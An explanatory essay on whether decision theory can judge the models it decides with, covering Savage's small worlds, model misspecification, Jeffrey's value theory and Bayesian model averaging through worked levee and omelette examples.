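# Can decision theory tell you which model to decide with?

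## Choosing an act and choosing a model

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will result. Its best-known rule is to maximize expected utility. A person following the rule gives each possible result of an act a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the result's probability, adds up the products, and takes the act with the highest total. Economists use the rule to explain, for example, the demand for insurance, and many philosophers regard it as a leading account of rational choice.

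To apply the rule, someone must first write down the possible results and their probabilities. This list is a model of the situation, and it may be a bad one. Philosophers, statisticians and economists disagree about whether the theory that ranks the acts can also judge the model.

### The parts of a decision problem

Most modern treatments follow the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 divided a decision problem into acts, states and consequences. An act is something one can do. A state is a way the world might be; the states must exclude one another, and between them cover every possibility. A consequence is what results from an act in a state. Savage treated an act f as a function, so that f(s) is the consequence of f in state s. Write u for the utility of a consequence and P for the probability of a state. The expected utility of an act is then

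EU(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states s.

A town on a river must decide whether to build a levee. Building it lowers utility by 3 units and stops every flood. A flood without a levee lowers utility by 100 units.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −3 | −3 |
| Do not build | −100 | 0 |

Building has an expected utility of −3 whether or not the river floods. Not building has an expected utility of −100 times the probability of a flood, so building is the better choice when that probability is above 3%.

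Suppose the town has two models. In model 1, the flood probability is 2%, so going without a levee has an expected value of −2 and the town should not build. In model 2, the probability is 6%, so going without has an expected value of −6 and the town should build. Both calculations are correct, and the town can't tell from either model which one to use.

It is tempting to reply that evidence will sort this out. Evidence enters by Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (a probability before the evidence) into a posterior (the probability after it):

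P(s | e) = P(e | s) P(s) / P(e).

Suppose an engineer finds heavy silt in the riverbed, and the town thinks this finding is 60% probable if a flood is coming and 20% probable if not. Starting from model 1's prior of 2%, the posterior is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.196), or about 5.8%, so building is now the better choice on model 1 as well. But the calculation also relies on the 60% and the 20%, which are part of the model too, and if they are wrong, the posterior is wrong.

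From here on, "model" means the acts, states, consequences and probabilities together. Statisticians use the word for the probability distribution alone. The *act question* is which act is best, given a model. The *model question* is whether a model represents reality well enough to decide with, or which of several does. A *reduction* is an attempt to answer the model question with the same theory that answers the act question.

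Expected utility theory is conditional on a model. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, stresses that the theory requires people to pick an option with the greatest expected benefit if they frame a problem as a table of states and consequences, but doesn't require them to frame it that way. Bradley still thinks some frames are better than others. A good one includes only features that affect the choice (such as rain, if you are deciding whether to take an umbrella), leaves out those the decider has no means of judging, and doesn't take more effort than the stakes justify.

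These criteria are sensible, but applying them takes the same kind of judgment that is in dispute. On Bradley's account, a feature is relevant if the choice is sensitive to values one might *reasonably* assign to it. The flood probability is therefore irrelevant to someone who thinks no value above 2.5% is reasonable, but relevant to someone who allows 6%.

A decision table can also mislead while looking complete. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers a choice between a year on a boat in the Caribbean and a year at home. If there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, the boat has the higher expected utility, 110 to 100. But Thoma calls the table hopelessly underspecified. The sailor also cares whether the money will last, and the table has no column for money. In the table, a year on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, but the same year with no money would surely have a different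 utility, so it isn't clear which outcome the 200 applies to.

### How a model can fail

The levee model can fail in at least four ways, and they don't all do the same damage.

Its probabilities may be wrong. That is the dispute between 2% and 6%.

A model may leave out a state. Suppose nobody thought of cloudbursts over the town itself. Without a levee, the rain drains into the river, but with a levee it pools behind the wall and does 50 units of damage. If the chance of a cloudburst is 8%, this lowers the expected value of building by 4 units, to −7, which makes building worse than not building, even on model 2. An omitted state doesn't change the ranking if it hurts the town equally whether it builds or not. For example, the town might have forgotten that a dam upstream could burst and send the same damaging flood over any levee.

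Both models may leave out a useful act. Suppose the town could set up a warning system for 1 unit that cuts flood damage from 100 to 30. This act is worth −1.6 on model 1 and −2.8 on model 2, which beats both of the original acts on either model. Looking for another act would then have helped the town more than arguing about whether the chance of a flood is 2% or 6%.

The model may also misdescribe the consequences. In the table, the levee stops every flood. If it stops only half of them, building and not building have the same expected value at a flood probability of 6%.

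The philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler have a longer list. A person looking at a table like the town's can be unsure what states there are (*state space uncertainty*), which state is the actual one (*state uncertainty*), what would follow from each act in each state (*option uncertainty*), and how much each consequence is worth (*ethical uncertainty*). They can also be unsure what consequences there are, which acts are feasible, and what rule to use for ranking the acts. The probabilities in the formula directly measure only state uncertainty. How ethical uncertainty is resolved can also determine the decision. If a flood is as bad as losing 40 units rather than 100, building the levee is worthwhile only if the probability of a flood is above 7.5%, and neither model supports building it.

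Bradley and Drechsler sort these doubts along three dimensions. The first is the nature of the judgment: what is possible (modal), what is the case (empirical), or what is desirable (normative). The second is its object, which is either the actual world or what would happen if things were otherwise. Whether the river will flood is a factual question, while whether a levee would hold if the town built one is counterfactual until the town builds it. The third is severity, which runs from certainty through mild uncertainty (enough information for a precise judgment) and severe uncertainty (enough for only a partial one) to ignorance.

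Bradley and Drechsler's main thesis is that one can often turn one kind of doubt into another, but that doing so makes the doubt more severe. The town, unsure whether the levee would hold, can split the state "flood" into "flood that a levee would stop" and "flood that it would not". Every cell of the table then has a definite consequence again, but the new states need probabilities, and for an untested design there may be nothing to base them on. Bradley and Drechsler compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of the carpet to another, where it makes a bigger heap. They offer the thesis as a rough generalization, and it probably has exceptions. If engineers have watched a hundred levees of the same design, splitting the state makes the doubt only slightly more severe.

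### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists draw different distinctions, based on what is known about the probabilities. In this literature, a "model" is a probability distribution over states, as in statistics. Hansen and Marinacci (2017), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, define *risk* as uncertainty within a model, where the probabilities of outcomes are known. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty across models, when the weights they deserve are unknown. *Misspecification* is uncertainty about the models themselves, which are approximations with unknown flaws. If the town accepts model 2, its remaining uncertainty about the river is risk. If it is sure that either 2% or 6% is right but can't say which, it faces ambiguity. If it suspects that the right figure is 4%, or 15%, or one it hasn't thought of, it is worried about misspecification.

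In *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*, Berger, Berger and colleagues (2020) applied the same distinction to governments facing COVID-19. Uncertainty across models covered unknown inputs, such as how much transmission occurred in each age group, and the spread of forecasts from rival research groups. Uncertainty about models covered anything that all the groups might have left out or got wrong in the structure of their models. They suggest thinking of it as uncertainty over the predictions of models that nobody has developed yet. They also hold that every model is misspecified in some way because it simplifies.

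If every model is wrong, it is useless to ask whether a model is true. The model question is therefore whether a model is good enough *to decide with*. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, quote the statistician George Box's advice that a scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong", and what is important depends on the use. Grünwald (2016), in *Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses*, says that a wrong model can be adequate for one prediction task and grossly inadequate for another. Suppose the river's true flood probability is 12% and model 2 puts it at half that. The town that follows model 2 still builds the levee, which is the right choice, but an insurer who uses model 2 to price flood cover will take in only half of what the claims cost.

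Ambiguity and misspecification can be distinguished without referring to a "true" probability of flooding. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describes them as two stances a person can take toward a list of models. Under ambiguity, the person is committed to the view that, with enough of the right evidence, their belief would settle on some model on the list. Under misspecification, the person still uses the list but doesn't make that commitment.

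Without the assumption that one of the models is correct, it is harder to say what a probability on a model means. A prior of 60% on model 2 ordinarily means a 60% chance that model 2 is the correct one. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-making under model misspecification* that this reading no longer works when perhaps none of the models is correct. They suggest that the 60% might instead be the chance that model 2 is the best approximation available. That reading is coherent, but it doesn't tell the town whether to rely on model 2, because the better of two approximations can still be a poor one.

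The formal version of misspecification is also narrower than the four failures above. Ghirri and colleagues describe a decision problem by its acts, its states, its consequences, a function linking them, and a set of probability models. Misspecification is doubt about the set of models. No distribution over "flood" and "no flood" can assign probability to a cloudburst that nobody listed as a state, so one still needs Bradley and Drechsler's list for missing states, missing acts and misdescribed consequences.

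There is some evidence that people respond to the layers differently. In *Three layers of uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2022) had 125 students consider bets on the colour of a card drawn from various decks. One deck had one of two stated mixes of black and red, with an equal chance of each. Another had one of the same two mixes, with the chances unknown. A third was at least 50% likely to have one of the two, but might have some other mix. On average the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid the unknown chances, and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility of an unlisted mix. A follow-up with risk professionals supported the same distinction. Anyone who saw no reason to favour black over red and maximized expected utility would have given up nothing in either case. Much of the disagreement over the model question is about whether such caution is prudent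 or a mistake, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

### Four answers and a test

Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, describe a dilemma for anyone who doubts a model. If you knew precisely how the model was wrong, you would repair it, but if you allow that it might be wrong in any way at all, you may find little of value to say about the decision. There are four main views about what to do between these extremes.

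(a) *Doubt about a model is ordinary uncertainty over finer states.* One can include which model is right in the description of the state, give it a probability, and use the formula as before. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, sets out a two-stage version that evaluates each act under each probability model, then combines the results using a prior over the models. This approach rests on the central Bayesian tenet that one can attach probabilities to every kind of uncertainty. However, Marinacci takes the set of models as given.

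(b) *Adopting a model is an act, and has an expected utility.* The town needs only a good decision, not the truth about the river. If 6% is the right figure, following model 1 loses the town 3 units compared with the best act. If 2% is right, following model 2 loses it 1. To calculate an *expected* utility from those losses, the town needs a probability for each case, so model 2's smaller loss is not enough to justify choosing it. The losses also depend on a table that sets the loss from a flood at 100 and assumes the levee never fails.

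(c) *Some other formal rule covers model doubt.* Perhaps a more cautious rule than expected utility, with its own axioms, will do better. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive one that also takes account of probability distributions outside the models a person has put forward, but they too take the set of models as given.

(d) *None of these suffices, and judging models is a separate activity.* On this view, judging whether a model is fit to use has its own methods and standards, and we maximize expected utility only after we have done that. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a "small world", meaning a suitably simplified problem. Someone who holds this view can still think that maximizing expected utility is the right rule once a model has been chosen.

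The test for each of them is whether it settles the model question without relying on another unexamined model. Suppose the town gives models 1 and 2 equal weight. The average flood probability is then 4%, and the town should build. But the equal weights, together with the assumption that there are only these two models, make a third model that nobody has checked. If the weights are nine to one in favour of model 1, the average is 2.4% and the town should not build.

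The test is arguably too hard, since every inquiry takes something for granted, and a proposal that fails it may still be worth having. The weights on two models might be easier to judge than the flood probability was, in which case the town has made progress. But a proposal that fails the test hasn't replaced judgment about models with calculation. The test also applies to the separate-activity view. An expert who looks at the river and declares model 2 good enough may be relying on an unstated model of how rivers behave, and if so, the expert's judgment has the same gap as the calculation.

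## Savage's small worlds and when they can be trusted

Every decision table leaves something out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage asked when that is safe. He had a quick answer for particular gaps in a table, but a much less confident one for tables in general.

### Splitting the states

Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelette, and a sixth egg lies beside it, which you must either use or waste. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage's table lists the consequences below. The utilities in brackets are hypothetical, because Savage gave none.

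| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

If the egg has a 20% chance of being rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 8, breaking it into the saucer 8.6 and throwing it away 7.2, so the saucer is the best choice.

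Savage then imagines someone who isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. For that person, the top right cell has no definite entry. Savage replies that "nothing could be simpler": split each of the two states according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette, which gives four. Suppose that an omelette with a harmless bad egg in it is worth 8, and that a rotten egg would spoil the omelette with probability q, whether or not this egg is rotten. The bowl is then worth

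0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − q) × 8 = 9.6 − 1.6q,

which beats the saucer if q is below 62.5%.

The doubt about cooking is now one more probability, which the usual formula can handle. Savage thought it obvious that this works in full generality, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. This is an early statement of the view that doubt about a model is ordinary uncertainty over more finely described states. Other writers apply that view to rival probability models.

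It is a sound way to fill a known gap. But the best act now depends on q, and a cook who has never come across a rotten egg has as little basis for estimating q as the town had for an untested levee.

The list of acts can have gaps too. If the omelette is ruined, you will have to decide what to eat instead, and the table has no place for that decision. Savage again enlarges the table. He splits "break into bowl" into several acts. One is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the omelette is ruined, and another is to break it into the bowl and take the family to a restaurant in that case. An act is then a plan that covers every contingency.

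### Look before you leap

Neither remedy has a stopping point. Savage called the principle behind them "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it would have you list every policy for the rest of your life in full detail, consider each under every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it, and people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

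Savage thought there was some truth in both "look before you leap" and the opposite proverb, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it." He took the second to mean confining your attention to a world small enough that you can look before you leap within it. He used this idea to defend applying a theory of complete plans to people who can't make them.

For Savage, a smaller world ignores some distinctions between the states of a larger one but doesn't drop any states (though one might also drop those one considers virtually impossible). A world consisting of one brown egg has two states, good and rotten. A world consisting of the whole dozen that the egg belongs to has 4,096 states, and the smaller world's "rotten" covers 2,048 of them. Savage thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, so he saw the appeal of using one world, the entire history of the universe,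 for all purposes. His main objection was that this world is too vague, and that making it precise would probably mean giving up its universality.

Savage wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He believed that the choice may be a matter of judgment and experience, with no complete and sharply defined principles. He added that everyone has a lot of practice at choosing and that people's choices largely agree.

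This admission is consistent with the remark, a page earlier, that nothing could be simpler. Splitting states can represent a doubt once someone has decided it is worth representing, but it doesn't help the cook decide whether to worry about rotten eggs, the gas supply or the guests' allergies. Shafer (1986) later argued in *Savage Revisited* that people construct their small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy with a gambler's problem.

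### A small world inside a grand one

Later in the book, Savage tried to say at least what would make a small world satisfactory. He pretended that the complete decision problem, the grand world, was available and examined small worlds in relation to it. He said he did this tongue in cheek and for want of a better method.

Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three enjoyments he can be sure of, but the value of each depends on things he doesn't know. The convertible is more fragile, which he will mind less if he gets to take a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in the family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the cash, and if prices soar, he will be glad to own anything durable. Savage suspected that the value of nearly everything people call a consequence, such as owning a convertible, depends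 on unknowns in this way.

His construction takes this at face value. In the grand world, there are states s with a probability P, and each act has a value in each state. Savage builds the small world out of these parts:

- A small-world state is a set of grand-world states. "Dry summer" lumps together dry summers with and without illness, inflation and a holiday.
- A small-world consequence is a grand-world act. Owning the convertible is a function h, where h(s) is what owning it is worth in state s.
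- A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state, much as a lottery ticket assigns prizes to draws.

Each grand-world state belongs to a small-world state, which determines the prize a ticket pays. The ticket's real worth is the average, weighted by P, of the prize's value in each grand-world state. Jones, working inside the small world, has only a table with "convertible" in some of its cells, and he gives the convertible the same value in every grand-world state.

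On Savage's account, the levee town's mistake about cloudbursts is the entry of −3 for building. That entry stands for a grand-world act that is worth −3 in most states and −53 in a cloudburst. The town's two states, "flood" and "no flood", do cover every possibility, including cloudbursts.

Savage's theory rests on seven postulates about preferences. Someone who satisfies them all ranks acts as if by expected utility, and their preferences determine their probabilities. Savage calls a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if Jones's preferences within it satisfy the postulates. It is a *microcosm* if, in addition, the probability of each small-world event matches the one P gives it in the grand world, and the utility of each prize equals its expected value there.

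Three of the postulates hold automatically in the small worlds that Savage considers, but the other four must be checked. Jones must prefer some prize to another. His preference between two prizes must not reverse when he learns which small-world event has happened, unless he thought the event virtually impossible. The prize must not affect which of two events he would rather bet on. Finally, the world must be divisible into events so improbable that changing the prize in any one of them wouldn't reverse a strict preference between two acts.

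The rule against reversals is easy to violate. In another of Savage's examples, a person going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would switch to the racket on learning that the picnic won't be near water. Savage attributes the reversal to mistakenly treating ownership of a bathing suit as a consequence. In his view, consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims.

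### Bets that reveal the wrong probabilities

In Savage's theory, a person's probabilities come from the bets they prefer. Take two prizes, g and h, where h has the higher expected value. A bet on an event B pays h if B happens and g if it doesn't. In the grand world, this bet is worth

E(h | B)P(B) + E(g | not B)P(not B).

Here E(h | B) is the average value of h in the states where B happens. Because E(g) = E(g | B)P(B) + E(g | not B)P(not B), the value of the bet can also be written as

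E(g) + E(h − g | B)P(B).

Someone who treats each prize as having one fixed value would write it as E(g) + E(h − g)Q(B), where Q(B) is the probability that their bets reveal. Setting the two expressions equal gives Savage's formula:

Q(B) = E(h − g | B)P(B) / E(h − g).

In a pseudo-microcosm, Q satisfies the rules of probability. It is never negative, it adds up over mutually exclusive events, and it equals 1 for the whole world. Savage showed that no other probability agrees with the person's ranking of bets. But Q(B) equals P(B) only if the advantage of h over g is the same, on average, when B happens as it is overall.

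Suppose Jones thinks that a dry summer has probability 0.5, and that a convertible is worth 3 if the summer is dry and 1 if it is wet. The other prize is nothing, worth 0 in any weather. The convertible's expected value is 2, so

Q(dry) = (3 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

Jones's choices would support this. To him, a ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is dry is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A ticket that wins a convertible unless two coin tosses both come up tails is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. He is indifferent between them, so an observer who assumes that a convertible has the same value in any weather will conclude that Jones thinks a dry summer is 75% likely.

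The full set of postulates requires arbitrarily improbable events, so two kinds of weather aren't enough. We can get such events by adding an infinite series of coin tosses, independent of the weather and the car's value. Each further toss splits every state into two equally likely halves. With these tosses, Jones's small world satisfies all seven postulates. It is a pseudo-microcosm but not a microcosm, and nothing about his bets looks irrational.

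The harm this does is less obvious, because Savage found, to his surprise, that the *utilities* are right in every pseudo-microcosm. The utility of a prize is its expected value in the grand world, so Jones will correctly rank tickets that pay in convertibles. A probability of 0.75 times a utility of 2 is the true value of the ticket on a dry summer, because the mistake about the probability cancels the mistake of treating the prize as fixed.

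The harm comes when someone uses the 0.75 for another purpose. Suppose the levee town thinks that a flood is 2% likely, and that money is worth twice as much to it after a flood, when it has to rebuild. Its bets for money will then reveal a probability of

(2 × 0.02) / (2 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98) ≈ 3.9%.

The utilities in the levee table already measure how bad each result is for the town, so the right probability to use with them is 2%, and the town should not build. An adviser who inferred 3.9% from the town's bets would tell it to build.

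Other prizes can expose the mistake. Suppose Jones can also win an old sedan worth 0.8 in any weather, and he can bet either on a dry summer or on someone drawing one of 60 marked tickets out of 100. If the prize is the convertible, he prefers to bet on the weather (1.5 against 1.2), but if it is the sedan, he prefers the draw (0.48 against 0.4). The event he prefers to bet on depends on the prize, so the postulates fail and Jones has a warning. He gets no warning if the weather changes the value of every prize in the same proportion. This is the case in Savage's own example of a pseudo-microcosm that isn't a microcosm, where all the prizes, apart from one worth zero, are multiples of a single function that varies from state to state.

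### The condition that Savage could not check

From the formula, Q equals P if

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

for every event B with positive probability. Savage showed that in a pseudo-microcosm it is enough for this to hold for one pair of prizes whose expected values differ. When B is a dry summer and h and g are the convertible and nothing, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.

To check the condition, Jones has to know what a convertible is worth in a dry summer on average, allowing for holidays, illnesses and inflation. He adopted a small world to avoid having to consider all that. Savage admitted that the condition seems impossible to verify "without taking the grand world much too seriously".

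Savage took some comfort in knowing that two prizes would be enough if each had the same value in every grand-world state, since they would automatically satisfy the condition. But such a prize would be a true grand-world consequence, and after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla he had to concede that this idea also requires taking the grand world pretty seriously.

Constant prizes also cause trouble in Savage's derivation of utilities. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that it tacitly assumes a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that yields that consequence in every state. In the omelette problem, one such act would produce a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. They prove that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences. Preferences among bets on those two determine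 the probabilities. The utility of an act ranked between them is then the probability of getting the better one in a bet that is just as good as the act.

This is an improvement, since two constant acts are much easier to find than one for every consequence. But it doesn't solve Jones's problem. In Gaifman and Liu's setup, two acts count as constant if the preference between them is the same whatever event happens. Jones prefers a convertible to nothing in both kinds of summer, so that pair qualifies, and it yields 0.75.

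Jones could instead follow Savage's advice about the bathing suit and list "convertible in a dry summer" and "convertible in a wet summer" as separate consequences, worth 3 and 1. These have definite values as far as the weather goes. But nobody can give him a convertible in a dry summer if the summer is wet, so he can't use it as the prize in a bet on the weather. His bets give the wrong probability when he describes the prizes coarsely, and some of them become impossible when he adds this detail.

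Savage still thought one could be confident in some cases. If someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the number affects an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so a car is worth the same whichever number comes up. More exactly, the results of the draw are statistically independent of the grand-world acts that serve as prizes, and the condition follows. Savage wanted a simple way to define this independence in terms of preferences, but didn't have one.

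Few important decisions are like this, because Savage's condition is easiest to believe for the events that matter least. People care about floods whether or not they have bet on them, and a flood changes what money, a house or a boat is worth.

The condition doesn't have to hold exactly for a small world to be useful, though. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for its opposite gives

Q(B) / Q(not B) = [E(h − g | B) / E(h − g | not B)] × P(B) / P(not B).

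The odds are therefore off by a single factor, the ratio of the prize's advantage when B happens to its advantage when B doesn't. For the convertible the ratio is 3, which turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1. If Jones were sure that the ratio was between 1 and 1.2, a true probability of 50% could appear as 54.5% at most, and he could probably accept that error. Bounding one ratio takes far less knowledge than describing the grand world, but it still requires a judgment about the grand world. Jones's bets can't supply that judgment when every prize depends on the weather in the same way.

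Savage felt that the chance of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was remote. He gave no argument for this, and he thought his failure to find a usable criterion for telling them apart was a reason for caution.

### Small worlds without a grand standard

Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, rejects judging small worlds by the grand one. On Modica's account, people are unaware of finer distinctions between states, rather than neglecting them. They may still suspect they have missed something, and this suspicion can affect their preferences.

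Imagine a cook whose table contains an act that yields a six-egg omelette in every listed state. If she trusted the table completely, she would value this act exactly as much as the omelette itself. If she suspects that she has left something out, she may value it less. The opposite holds for bad consequences: an act that ends in disaster in every listed state may seem slightly better than certain disaster. From axioms along these lines, Modica derives

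u(x) − u(x₀) = α(x) [v(x) − v(x₀)].

Here v(x) is the value of the consequence x, u(x) is the value of the act that yields x in every listed state, and x₀ is a consequence for which the two values are equal. The number α(x) lies between 0 and 1 and partly reflects how much she trusts her model. If x₀ is worth 0, the omelette is worth 10, and the act that yields the omelette in every listed state is worth 8, then α is 0.8.

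This makes distrust of a model observable. But α measures how much the cook trusts her model, and a reckless cook would have an α near 1. The value of α also doesn't affect how she ranks two acts in the same table. It matters only when she compares one of those acts with something she could have for certain, so her distrust might lead her to buy a ready-made omelette but not to use the saucer.

*Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) keeps a grand world but doesn't require all small worlds to come from a single list of states. Each group of related decisions has its own state space, with its own ordinary probabilities. The paper links these spaces by assuming, among other things, that a consequence received for certain is worth the same in each of them. The resulting theory can accommodate people who treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Within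 each small world, though, the probabilities still come from axioms like Savage's, so a world in which all the prizes are convertibles would yield 0.75 for a dry summer.

### Values that don't depend on the partition

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids constant prizes. Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits the theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds", and notes that the theorem behind it, by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, doesn't presuppose constant acts.

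In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the value V(A) of a proposition is how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. For any way of dividing the possibilities into B₁, B₂ and so on,

V(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ | A) V(A and Bᵢ).

The choice of division doesn't change the result. If Jones divides summers into dry and wet, the convertible is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If he then splits dry summers into two equally likely kinds, those with a holiday, when the convertible is worth 4, and those without, when it is worth 2, the total is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, which is again 2.

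Because Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of each state *given the act*, it also works for states that the act influences. Suppose the states are "the river damages the town" and "it doesn't". Building costs 3 units in either state, and Savage's formula uses the same probabilities whatever the town does, so not building comes out 3 units better however likely the damage is. That is absurd because the levee is meant to prevent the damage, so Savage's formula is unsuitable for states like these. In model 2, the chance of damage is zero with the levee and 6% without it, so Jeffrey's formula gives −3 for building and −6 for not building, as before.

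Part of Savage's problem does disappear. Jones assigns separate values to "convertible and dry" and "convertible and wet", so he never has to assume that a convertible is worth the same in every state, and the gap between pseudo-microcosms and microcosms does not arise.

But the formula doesn't supply the values that go into it. The figure of 3 for a convertible in a dry summer is right only if it is the correct average over holidays, illnesses and everything else that Jones left out. The town that forgot about cloudbursts values building at −3 however it divides up floods, but would have valued it at −7 if it had thought of them. Jeffrey's formula guarantees that a coarse table and a fine one agree if the same coherent set of values fills both, but someone who has filled in only the coarse table has no guarantee that a finer one would agree with it.

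A defender of Jeffrey can reply that Jones doesn't need to calculate the 3. He can ask himself directly how glad he would be to own a convertible in a dry summer, and it isn't clear why judgments about fine possibilities should have more authority than judgments about coarse ones. Jones might trust his overall view of the car, just as I might trust my overall view of a job offer more than a spreadsheet with forty rows. This is a fair reply, and it makes the theory usable by people with limited time. But suppose Jones later works through the holidays and illnesses and arrives at 2.2. Coherence requires him to change one of his figures but doesn't settle which. To trust the 3 before doing this work, he has to believe that he would still accept it afterwards, which is again a belief about the grand world.

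Jeffrey's theory also leaves probabilities less definite than Savage's. If values have an upper or lower limit, more than one set of probabilities fits the same preferences. For example, someone who already owns a convertible might think a dry summer is 50% likely and value dry and wet summers at 3 and 1. If everything she considers has a value above −2, her preferences are identical to those of someone who thinks a dry summer is 62.5% likely and values the two summers at 2.4 and about 1.33. An observer of her choices can't tell which of the two she is, much as an observer of Jones's bets can't tell whether he thinks a dry summer is 50% or 75% likely.

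Joyce doesn't accept Jeffrey's theory as a guide to choice, because it sometimes recommends an act that is sure to leave the person worse off. But he thinks any adequate theory of choice must rest on an account of value with Jeffrey's structure. The main rival to Jeffrey's theory is causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about. It has had its own difficulties with small worlds. In David Lewis's version, a person assigns probabilities to complete hypotheses about how everything they care about depends on what they do. Joyce objected that this doesn't fit the small-world decisions people actually face.

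In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) tries to repair Lewis's version by replacing those hypotheses with causal models, which specify how a limited set of variables influence one another. A person can write down such a model, but the standard methods for calculating an act's effects from it assume that it includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. If rain upstream causes both silt and floods, a town that leaves rain out of its model may conclude that silt causes floods, and dredge the river without reducing the flooding.

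## Treating rival models as uncertain states

A town that doubts its flood model can split each of its two states, "flood" and "no flood", according to whether model 1 or model 2 is correct, which gives it four states. Savage split states in the same way for the cook who was unsure about rotten eggs.

Statisticians call the standard version of this idea Bayesian model averaging. *On the Development of Probabilistic Projections of Country-level Progress* (2025) uses it to project how many pupils will reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics, and traces its foundations to work by Edward Leamer in 1978. The method is meant to address a problem that Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues describe in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999). In ordinary statistical practice, they argue, analysts pick one model out of several and then proceed as if it had generated the data, so their decisions are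 riskier than they think.

### How model averaging works

The town first gives each model M a prior probability. When it gets data D, it updates these by Bayes' rule, using P(D | M), the probability of the data in each model. It then averages the models' predictions, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

P(flood | D) = Σ P(flood | M, D) P(M | D).

Suppose the figures in the levee table are for a single year, and the town starts with a weight of 10% on model 2. As before, the average chance of a flood is 2.4%, and the town has no reason to build. Then a clerk finds that the river flooded in three of the past fifty years. A yearly flood chance of 6%, as in model 2, makes this record 3.8 times as probable as a chance of 2% does. The weight on model 2 therefore rises to about 30% and the average chance to 3.2%, which makes building the better choice.

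*Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026) uses the method to estimate the chance that several quantities will take extreme values together. The paper's reason for averaging is that anyone who picks a single model has to choose a scoring rule and may unknowingly exclude the right model.

### Two layers become one probability

If w is the weight on model 2, not building is worth

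−100 × [0.06w + 0.02(1 − w)] = −(2 + 4w).

Building is worth −3, so it wins when w is above 0.25.

The two-stage rule gives the same result, since −6w − 2(1 − w) is again −(2 + 4w). This is no accident. For any act f,

Σ P(M) [Σ P(s | M) u(f(s))] = Σ [Σ P(M) P(s | M)] u(f(s)).

The left side sums over states first and then over models, while the right side sums the same products in the opposite order. The bracket on the right is a single probability for the state s, and once the town has it, the town no longer needs to know how it was obtained. The decision is the same whether every engineer accepts a probability of 4% or the 4% is the average of 2% and 6%. As Marinacci notes, the two-stage rule therefore ignores the distinction between uncertainty within models and uncertainty across them.

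The models can be averaged into one probability like this only for a single uncertain event. If the yearly chance of a flood is 4% and the years are independent, the chance of floods in two given years is 0.16%. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the chance of both floods is 0.2%, because a flood in the first year is evidence for the 6% model. A town that expects to learn from observing the river, or to make more than one decision about it, has to keep track of the weight on each model.

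### The case for weighing models

Averaging turns the engineers' dispute into a disagreement about the probability of model 2. If one of them puts it at 40% and another at 70%, the town should build either way, so they don't need to settle the difference. Averaging also lets evidence narrow the dispute. Before the clerk found the record, only those who put more than 25% on model 2 had reason to build. Afterwards, anyone who had started above about 8% did.

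A town that refuses to weigh the models must still choose what to do. If it leaves the river alone, it acts as it would if it gave model 2 a probability below 25%. It may be better to state that probability and examine it.

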